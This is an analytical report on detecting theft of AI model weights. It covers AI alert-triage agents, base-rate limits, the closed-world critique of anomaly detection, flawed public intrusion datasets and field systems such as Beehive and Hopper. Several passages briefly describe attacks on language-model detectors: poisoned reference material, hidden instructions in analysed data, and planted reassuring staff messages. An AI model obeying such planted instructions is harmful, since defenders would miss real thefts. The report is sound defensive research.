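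Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave AI agents 1,247 alerts and let them search the surrounding logs. They tested five common agent designs, and each missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to attacks. The agents often took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Asking an agent to review its own decision reduced accuracy, because it reversed more correct decisions than wrong ones.

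The researchers then built AIDA, which divides the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, the second challenges that verdict without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and the third makes the final decision and needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and passed on 12 of 1,022 harmless ones. It used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and cost about 11 cents per alert. A small open-weight model did equally well on a subset of the alerts.

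The next table applies these results to the example lab's machine detector, with its precision of 0.045% and two false alarms a day.

| Second stage | r | q | Odds multiplied by | Final precision | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.045% | 2 a day |
| Experienced analysts, as Begimher and colleagues estimate | 85–90% | 20–30% | about 3 to 4.5 | 0.13–0.2% | about one every two days |
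| Agent in SIR-Bench | 97.1% | 26.6% | 3.7 | 0.16% | about one every two days |
| AIDA | 96.9% | 1.2% | 83 | 3.6% | about one every six weeks |

The agent in SIR-Bench removes almost three-quarters of the work, but the remaining alarms are hardly more likely to be real than before. AIDA makes a real difference because it leaves one alarm every six weeks, which a team could investigate very thoroughly even if about 27 in 28 were false. A company that wanted to block transfers automatically would need a lower share of false alarms.

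Precision is far higher in the tests than it would be where real attacks are rare. About 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench were real, so the agent's precision works out at 84%. In AIDA's test, attacks caused 18% of the alerts and precision was 94.8%. If only 0.01% of alerts were real, as at the supercomputing centre, AIDA's error rates would give a precision of about 0.8%.

Even AIDA's error rates may not carry over to weight theft. Of the 225 attack alerts in the sample, 220 came from two rules about web server errors, and neither rule produced any of the harmless alerts. Someone who knew this could have outperformed AIDA by sorting the alerts by rule number, without investigating any of them. AIDA did not have this information, so its result still reflects real investigation, but the attacks may have been unusually easy to tell from normal activity. A thief's upload and an engineer's upload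 can look much more alike. In a second scenario, with 337 alerts and attacks behind about 6% of them, AIDA's precision was still 90.5%, but that figure is based on very few mistakes.

A second stage for very rare attacks is hard to test. For half of the example lab's alarms to be real, the second stage could pass on at most about one false alarm in 2,300. A test with 1,022 harmless alerts is too small to show that a system meets this limit. Even if the system had dismissed all of them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, about seven times the limit. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening and found that only a small minority had evidence from real operations.

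Anthropic (2026) has described its own second stage, a system called CLUE that uses Claude to investigate every incoming alert. The share of alerts that were false positives fell from about a third to 7% after the company introduced it. If CLUE keeps every real alert, it removes about 85% of the false ones, which would multiply the odds that an alert is correct by about 6.6. The other 93% of alerts are not necessarily intrusions. CLUE has separate labels for "true positive" and "malicious", so an alert can apparently be correct without an attack. Anthropic also says that it is still working out how to measure what CLUE misses.

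CLUE's main advantage may be its access to staff messages, internal documents and code as well as security logs. It can use these to trace false alarms to harmless causes, such as maintenance that a team had planned, and its mistakes should be fairly independent of a traffic detector's. However, an intruder with a staff account might be able to plant a reassuring message.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a field study at a university where analysts used an AI assistant on 108 tickets. The analysts reused at least part of its report in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The assistant called 40 tickets uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which the analysts knew students often set up. The assistant had the evidence from the logs but no information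 about how common these student tunnels were. It still saved its heaviest users an estimated 30–50% of their time, so its main effect was to reduce the time spent on each alarm.

If alarms take less work to investigate, a company can lower its thresholds, which can help to catch thieves even when precision does not improve. Anthropic says CLUE now examines low-confidence signals that nobody previously had time for. If the example lab lowered its egress threshold from three standard deviations to one, it would get about 58 false alarms a year instead of one every two years. A thief who took 5 GB in a day would then set off the alarm 23% of the time, up from 0.3%. Precision would fall slightly, from about 0.2% to 0.14%. Total traffic on the day of the theft would look much like that of any other busy day, so the second stage would have to find some other trace, such as an unexplained login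 or file read.

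## The argument that intrusion detection is an open-world task

Because attacks are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. There is also a separate argument that a learned detector is unlikely to be good in the first place. In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) observed that researchers had been designing anomaly detectors for more than 20 years, yet hardly any that used machine learning were running in real networks. Operators mostly ran Snort, which relies on signatures. Sommer and Paxson concluded that finding intrusions differs fundamentally from the tasks machine learning was doing well at, such as reading scanned text, translating, recommending products and filtering spam.

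### The six premises

They argue first that learning algorithms are good at recognising things that resemble their training examples. A spam filter trains on large amounts of both spam and ordinary mail, and most new messages resemble one or the other. Anomaly detection is meant to catch new attacks, for which nobody can supply training examples.

A detector that trains only on normal activity therefore needs a nearly perfect model of what is normal. Sommer and Paxson relate this to the closed-world assumption, a term they took from a data-mining textbook by Ian Witten and colleagues. Someone who makes this assumption specifies only positive examples and takes everything else to be negative. Here the positive examples are normal activity, so the detector treats activity as harmless if its model accepts it as normal and as an attack otherwise. The assumption is true only if the model accepts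 all harmless activity and no attacks.

The third premise is that errors have serious consequences. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a company that misses an intrusion can lose its most valuable files. False alarms use up analysts' time, and Axelsson's calculation shows how few false alarms a company can tolerate when attacks are rare.

The next difficulty is the semantic gap between detecting that something is unusual and establishing that it is an attack. The meaning of an unusual transfer often depends on local policy, because one organisation may forbid transfers that another makes every day.

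Network traffic is also extremely varied, because it consists of many separate sessions with different programs, users and purposes. Averaging over longer intervals smooths it less than one might expect. Sommer and Paxson illustrated this with packet counts that Leland and colleagues recorded on an Ethernet network in August 1989. The counts looked about equally uneven whether each covered a hundredth of a second or 100 seconds. If the fluctuations in successive intervals were independent, the variance of an average over m intervals would fall as 1/m. In this kind of traffic, known as self-similar, it falls only as 1/m^β, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.4, averaging over 10,000 intervals reduces the standard deviation by a factor of about 6 instead of 100. A detector that raises too many alarms over one-second bursts may therefore do little better with one-minute bursts, although daily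 totals can be steadier.

Finally, detectors are hard to evaluate. Companies rarely share real traffic, and the public datasets have serious flaws. An attacker can also study the detector and change tactics, a problem that does not arise in handwriting recognition.

These premises depend on one another. Variety in normal traffic would hardly matter if false alarms did no harm, and harmful errors would be tolerable if that traffic were simple enough to model almost perfectly. Sommer and Paxson allow for both exceptions, writing that the closed-world assumption "can work well if the model is very precise, or mistakes are cheap". They also see a place for machine learning in intrusion detection, and think it is more promising the more precisely the defender can define the context in which it operates. Whether their argument applies to model weights therefore depends on how precisely an AI developer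 can define what its servers do.

### The reply from predictable servers

Sean Peisert of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory quoted the argument in *Cybersecurity for HPC Systems*, a 2018 talk about supercomputers, and asked what would follow if there were "less diversity in the events, and greater semantic understanding". A supercomputer mostly does mathematics, so its activity should be more regular than an office network's. Peisert and his colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which scientific program was running, using the program's processor use and the messages passed between processors. It was right 95–99% of the time across dozens of programs.

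That is good evidence that the activity is regular, but weaker evidence that machine learning can detect intrusions. The classifier had examples of every program it needed to recognise, which is the kind of task that Sommer and Paxson say suits machine learning. An error rate of 1–5% would also mean 10 to 50 misidentified programs a day on a machine that ran 1,000 a day. In addition, a thief can copy a file without running a large computation.

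Gegan (2021), in *Anomaly Detection for the Science DMZ*, applied the same reply to data transfer nodes, here the gateways of research networks. These machines run little besides file-transfer and monitoring software, and they mostly carry a few large, long-lasting flows rather than the many short ones found on office networks. Gegan set up a server on a 10 Gbit/s link, copied files to it from test machines on a US research network to simulate realistic work, and recorded measurements such as how often the processor switched between tasks. A clustering algorithm used these measurements to detect a flood of bogus connection requests. In a related experiment, similar measurements revealed remote sessions that an insider could disguise to smuggle data out.

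However, such a gateway may be the worst place to look for stolen weights, because a theft of weights is a large, long-lasting transfer, like the gateway's normal traffic. Narrowing the range of normal activity, N in the notation above, helps only if the theft falls outside what remains.

In industrial control systems, which run factories and power stations, harmless behaviour is closely tied to a deterministic physical process. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026) explains that detectors for these systems therefore typically learn that behaviour, such as the timing of packets or the state of the machinery. But it warns that a detector that monitors only one of these aspects can miss an attack that shows up in how they interact. According to *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), new devices,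 sites, manufacturers and processes can also shift the traffic substantially, making unknown attacks in particular harder to detect.

A server that answers customers' questions with one model is probably closer to a factory than to an office. It loads the weights when it starts, then answers requests. Guo and Tomlinson report that serving involves many small reads for many simultaneous requests, whereas training reads data in large batches and frequently saves checkpoints. A server that rereads the whole weight file without having restarted should stand out.

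The defender can also restrict what counts as normal activity. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a research environment with an allow-list for all outbound traffic. Private links to outside services keep the list short. With such a list, the defender decides what belongs in N instead of estimating it statistically. This also narrows the semantic gap, because an alarm means that a program tried to do something nobody had authorised. The cause may still be a typing error in a configuration file, but the analyst knows which rule the program broke and who can change that rule.

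This works only if the developer knows where every copy of the weights is. RAND warns of forgotten copies, such as leftover checkpoints or a copy that a researcher meant to keep only briefly. Rules that tightly control the official storage servers do not protect copies on other machines.

### Research clusters and networks that are not quite isolated

The reply is much less convincing for the clusters where researchers develop new models. OpenAI calls the work there "diverse and rapidly evolving" and says that exceptions to its security rules are sometimes vital, provided that other controls compensate. In one afternoon, a new experiment may introduce code, a dataset and a checkpoint location, much of which won't appear in a detector's eight weeks of history.

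Defenders can themselves change what counts as normal activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its leading models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one, restarting some under new controls and altering others. A significant number were still on hold in August 2026. A baseline from before the incident would have been out of date almost at once. The changes may help a detector in the longer run, because OpenAI also isolated risky workloads more strictly and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. This should leave fewer legitimate paths for the detector to model.

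Air-gapped networks are designed to have no connection to the internet, and many that carry Secret and Top Secret information run automatic tests to confirm this. Even so, one expert told RAND that unintended communications happened on such networks about 300 times a year. A capable attacker could exploit these lapses or cause them. In RAND's example, an attacker sabotages an important service so that staff, hurrying to repair it, connect a debugging device to a system that should have stayed isolated.

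The figure comes from a single expert and may refer to each network or to several together. Still, it suggests that even a carefully controlled network can be far from a closed world. Suppose the example lab's weight servers had 300 such events a year and, as before, a theft was under way on one day in a thousand. A detector that flagged every unintended communication and every day of theft would raise about 800 false alarms for each real one.

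But 300 a year is less than one a day, whereas the supercomputing centre in Illinois had tens of thousands of alerts a day. A team with one alarm a day can find the cause of each and often remove it. The detector can be useful even if the network isn't perfectly closed, as long as people can keep up with the exceptions.

### Open-set detection and pretrained models

Machine-learning researchers have since developed a more general version of the problem. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines the closed-set assumption as the premise that the categories in the data are the only ones that exist. A classifier that has learned only cats and dogs will label a horse as one or the other. An open-set classifier must correctly classify examples from the known categories and recognise when an example belongs to none of them. This is considerably harder because the number of unknown categories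 is unlimited.

A closed-set classifier assigns a new kind of theft to a known category, perhaps "normal", while a closed-world detector labels a new kind of research project an attack. Open-set methods avoid both mistakes by adding an "unknown" label, but somebody still has to work out whether the unknown activity is harmful.

Tests of these methods can hide that difficulty. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) withheld denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working, from one dataset's training data. For a second dataset, it withheld only Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server with slow connections. It also trained another model to predict the main classifier's errors, then tested whether that model could pick out the withheld attacks from an equal number of other examples.

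Withholding a category of attacks is a reasonable way to imitate a new attack. But because the category contained only attacks, the unfamiliar activity in the test was largely malicious, which repeats the closed-world assumption. A research cluster needs a test that also includes new harmless activity, such as an experiment with a tool that nobody has used there before.

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) restates the 2010 critique. It blames the closed-world assumption for detectors' failure to cope with the variety of real traffic, and treats Axelsson's base-rate argument as a formal version of the same point. But these are two separate problems. Axelsson's arithmetic would apply even if a detector's false positive rate were the same in use as in the laboratory, while Sommer and Paxson give reasons to expect it to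 be worse in use. The paper draws on both to argue for detectors that can reason and consult reference material. Such detectors might make fewer errors, but attacks would still be just as rare. They also create new vulnerabilities, including the two named in the paper's title. Attackers can corrupt the reference material or hide instructions in the data that the model reads.

Language models might help close the semantic gap, since they can read policies and incident reports as well as traffic data. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, expect them to use such context to reason about intrusions and explain their decisions. Another survey, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), gives a more cautious assessment. It attributes the limited use of language models in network intrusion detection mainly to the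 difference between ordinary language and low-level traffic data, which has a rigid structure and specialised protocols.

One remedy is to use language models. *From Flows to Words* (2025) turns each flow record into a short text, highlights signals that analysts already know, and asks a language model, with no further training, whether the flow is harmless or malicious. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) trains a model on logs from many kinds of system to learn their vocabulary and typical sequences, then produces a smaller version to detect anomalies in real time. Sequences matter because a single log entry often means little without the entries around it.

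Both methods may help a model work out what happened, but closing Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap mostly requires knowing whether it should have happened. Even when written in plain English, a flow record doesn't show whether anyone approved the transfer, and a model can't learn that from pretraining on other companies' traffic. Anthropic's CLUE can search staff messages for evidence of approval, whereas the university's AI assistant was often uncertain because it lacked local knowledge. So far, access to such knowledge seems more important for closing the gap than a better understanding of packets.

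### One detector on two clusters

Suppose the example lab keeps the same 2 TB of weights on two clusters. One only serves a single model to customers, and 400 researchers use the other daily. The lab installs the same detector on both. For eight weeks the detector learns each machine's usual programs, connections and traffic volumes, and then it flags anything new.

| Premise | Cluster serving one model | Research cluster |
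|---|---|---|
| Learning finds the familiar better than the new | Holds, but few new things are harmless | Holds, and new harmless activity is constant |
| The detector needs a nearly perfect model of normal activity | Holds, and the lab can come close | Holds, and the lab cannot come close |
| Errors are expensive | Holds for missed thefts; less so for false alarms, because other machines can take over from a suspect one | Holds for both, because stopping one machine can halt a training run lasting weeks |
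| Abnormal does not mean malicious | Holds, but a short list of permitted actions makes alarms easier to interpret | Holds fully |
| Activity is highly variable | Mostly fails: the number of requests varies, but the kinds of activity do not | Holds |
| Sound evaluation is hard | Holds, though results from staged thefts stay relevant for longer | Holds, and results soon go out of date |

As a hypothetical example, suppose software releases and repairs cause 40 new but harmless kinds of activity a year on the serving cluster. On the research cluster, 400 researchers each do something new but harmless ten times a year, for a total of 4,000. The detector flags all of these, along with 90% of the days on which a theft is under way. If a theft is under way on one day in a thousand on each cluster, each produces a real alarm about once every three years. Precision is then about 0.8% on the serving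 cluster and 0.008% on the research cluster.

Suppose the lab compares every alarm with its records of planned changes, and the records explain 95% of the false alarms. The serving cluster is left with two false alarms a year and a precision of about 14%. The research cluster still has 200 a year, and its precision is only 0.16%. The detector's alarms are then worth acting on in the serving cluster but are little more than leads in the research cluster. A thief who can file a convincing change request defeats the comparison in both clusters.

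The serving cluster keeps its advantage only while the model is used for narrow tasks. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI agents, and models that look up documents before answering, may exchange data with outside systems. If customers can ask the lab's model to browse the web, they effectively choose which addresses the cluster contacts, and no short list of destinations would cover them all. The lab could run the browser on separate machines that have no access to the weights. The servers holding the weights would then need to contact only those machines, so their list of destinations could stay short.

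## How learned detectors have performed in tests and in operation

Papers on learned intrusion detectors often report accuracy of about 99%, while the staff who handle the alarms say that most are false. Both can be true of the same detector, because accuracy is the share of all events judged correctly, and nearly all events are harmless. If 100 of the example lab's 10 million daily flows belong to a theft, a detector that is 99% accurate misjudges 100,000 flows a day, and one that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate.

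Researchers have mostly tested learned detectors on a few public datasets, where attacks can be much easier to find than in a working network.

### The DARPA evaluations and KDD Cup 99

Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the first large public tests, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory built an isolated network that imitated the traffic between an Air Force base and the internet. Software simulated hundreds of staff sending email, browsing the web and logging in to other machines. In 1998 the laboratory hid more than 300 attacks of 38 types in nine weeks of traffic. Developers trained their systems on the first seven weeks, in which the attacks were labelled, and then used them to search for unlabelled attacks in the last two. For two of the four categories of attack, denial of service and remote break-ins, the systems found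 roughly 80% of the types that had appeared in training but fewer than 25% of the new ones.

Lincoln Laboratory repeated the exercise in 1999 with more emphasis on new attacks. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues reported in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that the best system in each category detected an average of 72% of old attacks but only 19% of new ones, at no more than ten false alarms a day. Many of the systems used hand-written rules and missed new attacks because no rule matched them, so these figures don't measure the performance of machine learning alone. One anomaly detector, a neural network that monitored programs' requests to the operating system, caught all 11 attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights on a machine running Solaris.

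The 1999 test also included a small set of data thefts. In some of them, a user with permission to read secret files sent them out by email or file transfer. One system caught all six thefts from the Solaris machine, and another caught five. On the Windows and Linux machines, no system caught more than 40% of the thefts. The Solaris machine kept detailed audit logs but the Linux machine did not, and the developers had little experience with Windows logs. Good records of who read which file may therefore have mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

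John McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) is a detailed critique of both evaluations. McHugh, then at Carnegie Mellon University, objected mainly that Lincoln Laboratory had never shown that its artificial traffic caused false alarms at a realistic rate. Real traffic contains malformed packets and sudden floods from faulty software, which look suspicious but are harmless. The artificial network also carried little traffic, between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four days McHugh sampled, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500. Nearly all the attacks in the 1998 test data were aimed at a handful of machines, so a team could have reduced its false alarms by ignoring the others. McHugh accused nobody of doing this, and acknowledged that no one else had attempted an objective evaluation on such a scale.

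The figure of "ten false alarms a day" is hard to interpret because the 1999 network carried only about 411 MB a day. The example lab sends out roughly 2,400 times as much. If false alarms rose in proportion to traffic, as McHugh expected for a given mix of traffic, ten a day would become about 24,000. The increase would probably be smaller because the lab's transfers are likely to be larger, but the 1999 figure still can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the lab would have to handle.

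Many researchers used a processed subset of the 1998 data distributed for KDD Cup 99, a data-mining contest. The 24 entrants achieved high scores on what Lippmann and colleagues called a "constrained" task. *Hybrid Model For Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) reports that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records are repeats. If 900 of the 1,000 attack records in a test are copies of one flood, a detector that recognises only that flood has a detection rate of 90%. A later version, NSL-KDD, removes the repeats, but its traffic still comes from the 1998 imitation of an Air Force base.

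### What the audits of CIC-IDS2017 changed

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity released CIC-IDS2017 to overcome the weaknesses of older datasets, and it became one of the most widely used. It records five days of traffic in July 2017 on a purpose-built network, where software imitated office workers and automated tools carried out 14 types of attack. A program called CICFlowMeter turned the packets into about 2.8 million flow records with some 80 features each.

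Two kinds of flood and a port scan (a search for services that an attacker might exploit) account for 93% of the attack flows. These attacks are noisy, and a detector can hardly miss them. Botnet traffic, in which infected machines contact the person controlling them, makes up only 0.07% of all flows, so a detector could miss all of it and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

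Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, re-examined the original packets and found errors at almost every stage of the dataset's creation. Each side of an ordinary TCP connection sends a closing packet when it has finished, but CICFlowMeter ended its record at the first closing packet and put the remaining packets into a new record with the same label. These meaningless fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. The dataset's creators had also labelled traffic between an attacking machine and its victim during certain hours as an attack, even when the connection failed or carried no data. One of the flooding tools did not work as intended.

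Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows, relabelled the empty attack connections as harmless, and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on each version. The table shows each forest's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, for some categories.

| Category | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
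| Malicious scripts in web pages | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Password guessing on websites | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Database commands in web forms | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Overall accuracy was 99% for both versions, so it did not reflect these changes. Some scores are based on very few examples. The classifier scored zero on database commands, for instance, because it missed all three test flows of that type.

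Correcting the data mostly raised the scores. In the botnet category, two out of three attempts by infected machines to reach their controller had failed, and the classifier had learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic. Once the failures no longer counted as attacks, it learned more useful patterns, but the task also became easier. Labelling an empty connection harmless makes sense for a detector that judges each flow alone, though a defender would still want to know that an infected machine had tried to contact its controller.

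Other audits confirm that the errors affect detection results, though the direction of the effect can vary by attack. Lanvin and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, found further flaws in the labels and the packet capture, and showed that correcting them significantly changed supervised detectors' results. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the audit to the dataset's 2018 successor, and follow-up work produced improved versions. *Network Intrusion Detection*, a separate analysis, replaced CICFlowMeter with a new tool and reported significant improvements for every algorithm tested.

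Even before these corrections, papers that named the same dataset often used different data. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the number of flows per category across published work and found that researchers had interpreted the dataset differently, sometimes leaving out whole categories. A score of 99% in one paper may therefore come from an easier test than a score of 97% in another.

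### Ten common pitfalls

Similar problems affect research on malware, software vulnerabilities and other areas of security. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) defined ten pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from the field's four leading conferences. Two reviewers read each paper and resolved unclear cases in its favor. The examples below apply the pitfalls to the example lab.

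| Pitfall | How the example lab might fall into it |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | It tests a detector on office traffic, then installs it on the weight servers. |
| Inaccurate labels | It labels everything the red team's laptop sends during an exercise as theft, including software updates. |
| Data snooping | It trains on days picked at random from the whole year, so the detector has seen June before it judges May. |
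| Spurious correlations | Every staged theft uses the same machine, and the detector learns that machine's address. |
| Biased parameter selection | It tries 50 thresholds on the test data and reports the best result. |
| Inappropriate baseline | It compares one neural network with another, but never with a simple daily total. |
| Inappropriate performance measures | It reports 99.9% accuracy on 1,000 days with one theft, which a detector that never raises an alarm would match. |
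| Base-rate fallacy | Its detector catches 99% of thefts and flags 1% of harmless days, so it assumes that 99% of alarms are real. With theft on one day in a thousand, 9% are. |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | It replays old traffic but never runs the detector during a product launch. |
| Inappropriate threat model | It assumes that the thief does not know about the detector and will not slow down to avoid it. |

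Every paper that Arp and colleagues reviewed had at least three of the pitfalls they checked for. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of papers and data snooping in 73%. More than half had unrealistic threat models, laboratory-only evaluations or unsuitable performance measures. All 49 authors who replied to a survey by Arp and colleagues agreed that their own work might suffer from at least one pitfall. The sample included only four papers on network intrusion detection, so these percentages describe security research in general.

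One of the four was Kitsune, a detector that learns to reconstruct normal packets with small neural networks. Arp and colleagues retested it on its developers' recording of Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and other connected devices. As a baseline, they counted the packets in each ten-second window and flagged any count far outside the usual range. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this simple method detected 99.6% of malicious packets, while Kitsune, using 115 statistics and 13 neural networks, detected 88.2%. The baseline did so well partly because all harmless traffic in the recording seemed to stop when the attack began, about 74 minutes in. The test gave no reason to prefer Kitsune to the simpler method, but Arp and colleagues did not conclude that counting packets would catch Mirai in a real network or that Kitsune was useless against other attacks.

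Another experiment shows how much a shortcut can inflate a detector's score. Researchers who build detectors of malicious Android apps often take harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones mostly from Chinese app stores. Arp and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on such a mix, then repeated the experiment with both kinds of app from Google's store. The detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. In the mixed data, one of the strongest signs of a harmless app was the address of Google's store, so the classifier had partly learned where each app came from. A weight-theft detector could have the same flaw if its normal examples came from production servers and its theft examples from a test cluster.

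### Moving a detector to another network

Even a sound test on one network is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on another. Suppose a second lab copies the example lab's egress detector and relearns the expected daily totals, but keeps the alarm threshold of 60 GB above them. If the second lab's traffic varies more, with a standard deviation of 40 GB instead of 20 GB, it will get about 24 false alarms a year, compared with one every two years at the first lab. Raising the threshold to 120 GB restores the original rate, but the chance of catching a thief who takes 150 GB in a day is then about 77%, compared with more than 99.99% at the first lab.

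Learned shortcuts can cause a larger drop. Arp and colleagues measured such a drop in a different task, identifying programmers from their code. The data came from a programming contest, where many contestants pasted their own templates into every answer, including code they never used. When the researchers removed unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. After the researchers retrained the methods on cleaned files, accuracy was only 6–7% below the original level.

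Retraining might recover much of a network detector's performance in the same way, although a classifier would need labelled attacks from the new network. Transferring a detector between public datasets is harder because the datasets may differ in features and labels as well as traffic.

### Beehive and Hopper

Results from real companies avoid some of these problems. The two best-documented examples are old, but they describe their data and alarms in unusual detail.

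*Beehive* (Yen, Oprea and colleagues, 2013) analysed two weeks of logs from EMC, a large data-storage company whose security products recorded about 1.4 billion events, or roughly a terabyte of data, a day. Clocks were set to different time zones and network addresses moved from one machine to another, so Beehive first had to work out which machine had caused each event. It then calculated 15 features a day for each machine used mainly by one person. These included the number of websites the machine visited that nobody at EMC had visited before, signs of new software, connections that company policy had blocked, and sudden bursts of activity. A clustering algorithm grouped similar machines. On weekdays 27,000 to 35,000 machines were active, and nearly all of them fell into one large group. Beehive reported the machines furthest from the rest.

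The detector produced 784 reports, an average of 56 a day. At ten minutes each, a day's reports would take one person a little over nine hours to review. The researchers investigated every report and passed 81 puzzling ones to EMC's security team. The two groups attributed about 21% of the reports to malware, including adware and spyware. Another 39% were breaches of company policy, such as video streaming, and most of the rest involved unfamiliar but probably harmless software or websites. EMC's existing tools had raised alerts about only eight of the 784. Nobody knew how many machines were infected, so the study gives no detection rate.

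A precision of 21% is far better than the example lab could expect for weight theft, mainly because infected machines are common in a company of that size. Beehive would also be a poor detector of weight theft because its features count connections and destinations but not bytes, and to save time it discards traffic to destinations that many employees use. A thief who sent 2 TB to a popular cloud service over a few long connections might not stand out. Beehive also did not cover servers, which have no single main user.

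*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) looks for one stage of an attack, an intruder's movement between machines. Suppose an attacker takes over Alice's laptop, logs in to a server as Alice, finds Bob's password there and uses it to reach a machine that Alice isn't allowed to use. Hopper looks for both a switch to someone else's account and access to a machine that the original user has not recently reached.

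Each login record shows which account was used but not who used it, so Hopper links logins from the previous 24 hours into possible routes. If a route clearly switches accounts, a simple rule raises the alarm. But if the second account had also logged in that day to the machine where the switch appears, the last login could be its owner's. Hopper uses anomaly detection only in these unclear cases. It measures how rarely people have used the connection before the switch and the one after it, and how rarely any route has joined the first machine to the last. For each measure, it calculates the share of past routes that were less unusual, then multiplies the three shares. A route that was rarer than 90%, 95% and 99% of past routes would score about 0.85. With a budget of five alarms a day, Hopper flags a route if its score is at least as high as the 150th highest from the previous 30 days.

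Ho and colleagues tested Hopper on 784 million login records, collected over 15 months from 2,327 machines at the file-storage company Dropbox. They removed printing jobs, routine automated logins and other records that did not represent meaningful access, which left 3.5 million. Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks, or 94.5%, with about nine false alarms a day. The best earlier detector produced nearly eight times as many false alarms when catching the same number of attacks. Half of Hopper's 18 misses came from errors in Dropbox's records of machines and their owners. The other half were attacks that used only connections that legitimate users had made on at least three earlier days.

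Hopper's detection rate comes mostly from simulated attacks. Dropbox knew of no real attacks of this kind, so the researchers generated 326 and added them to the logs. The simulated attackers largely behaved as Hopper's design assumed, stealing passwords and using them to log in elsewhere. The one other attack in the test is better evidence, because Dropbox's red team planned it independently and the researchers did not look at it until they had finished the detector. Hopper ranked it as the most suspicious route of the day, but it is a single case. If Dropbox suffered one real intrusion a year, only about one alarm in 3,300 would point to it.

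Both systems kept the work manageable by giving analysts a short, ranked list. Hopper also shows the value of looking for something narrower than unusual logins. Flagging every login over a connection that nobody had used recently would have produced more than 1,600 alerts a month, even after the cleaning. *LATMA*, a later Hack In Paris talk that built on Hopper, says such detectors usually prove impractical because much login traffic is unusual without being malicious. Login records suit the task because they already list the account, the two machines and the time. People who knew the network also contributed a lot, with Dropbox's security team approving the lists of automated logins and service accounts that Hopper could ignore.

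The example lab could narrow the search further, to anyone who had reached a weight server by switching accounts. It couldn't use Hopper unchanged, because Hopper treats hardened gateway machines that require a fresh password and security key as safe. At Dropbox, it ignored short routes through them. A lab would probably put its weights behind such a gateway, so it would need another way to detect an intruder who had taken over an approved session.

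### Recent tests and the theft of weights

The most informative evidence from 2026 describes how AI systems handle alerts. It comes from SIR-Bench, the tests of AIDA, the university field study and Anthropic's figures for CLUE, and it cannot show how many attacks raised no alert.

Tests of the detectors still rely heavily on old data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and cleaned it further by removing exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. This left 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' version, which suggests that the great majority had been copies. The distinction in the paper's title matters for weight theft because a detector may withstand small, deliberate changes to attacks it knows and still fail to recognise a new kind.

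Careful cleaning does not add missing attacks to a dataset. The 2026 evaluation excluded infiltration, the category closest to an intruder working inside a company, because only 36 unique flows were left. Its test set had just 32 web attacks, so detecting or missing one changed the detection rate for that category by about three percentage points. About 27% of the test flows were attacks, a far higher share than a company would see.

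No AI developer appears to have published results from testing a learned detector against a staged theft of a frontier model's weights. The public datasets cannot substitute for such a test, partly because they are too small. CIC-IDS2017 contains a little over 40 GB of traffic, about a fiftieth of the example lab's 2 TB of weights. At its rate of traffic, the 1999 DARPA network would have taken more than 13 years to carry 2 TB.

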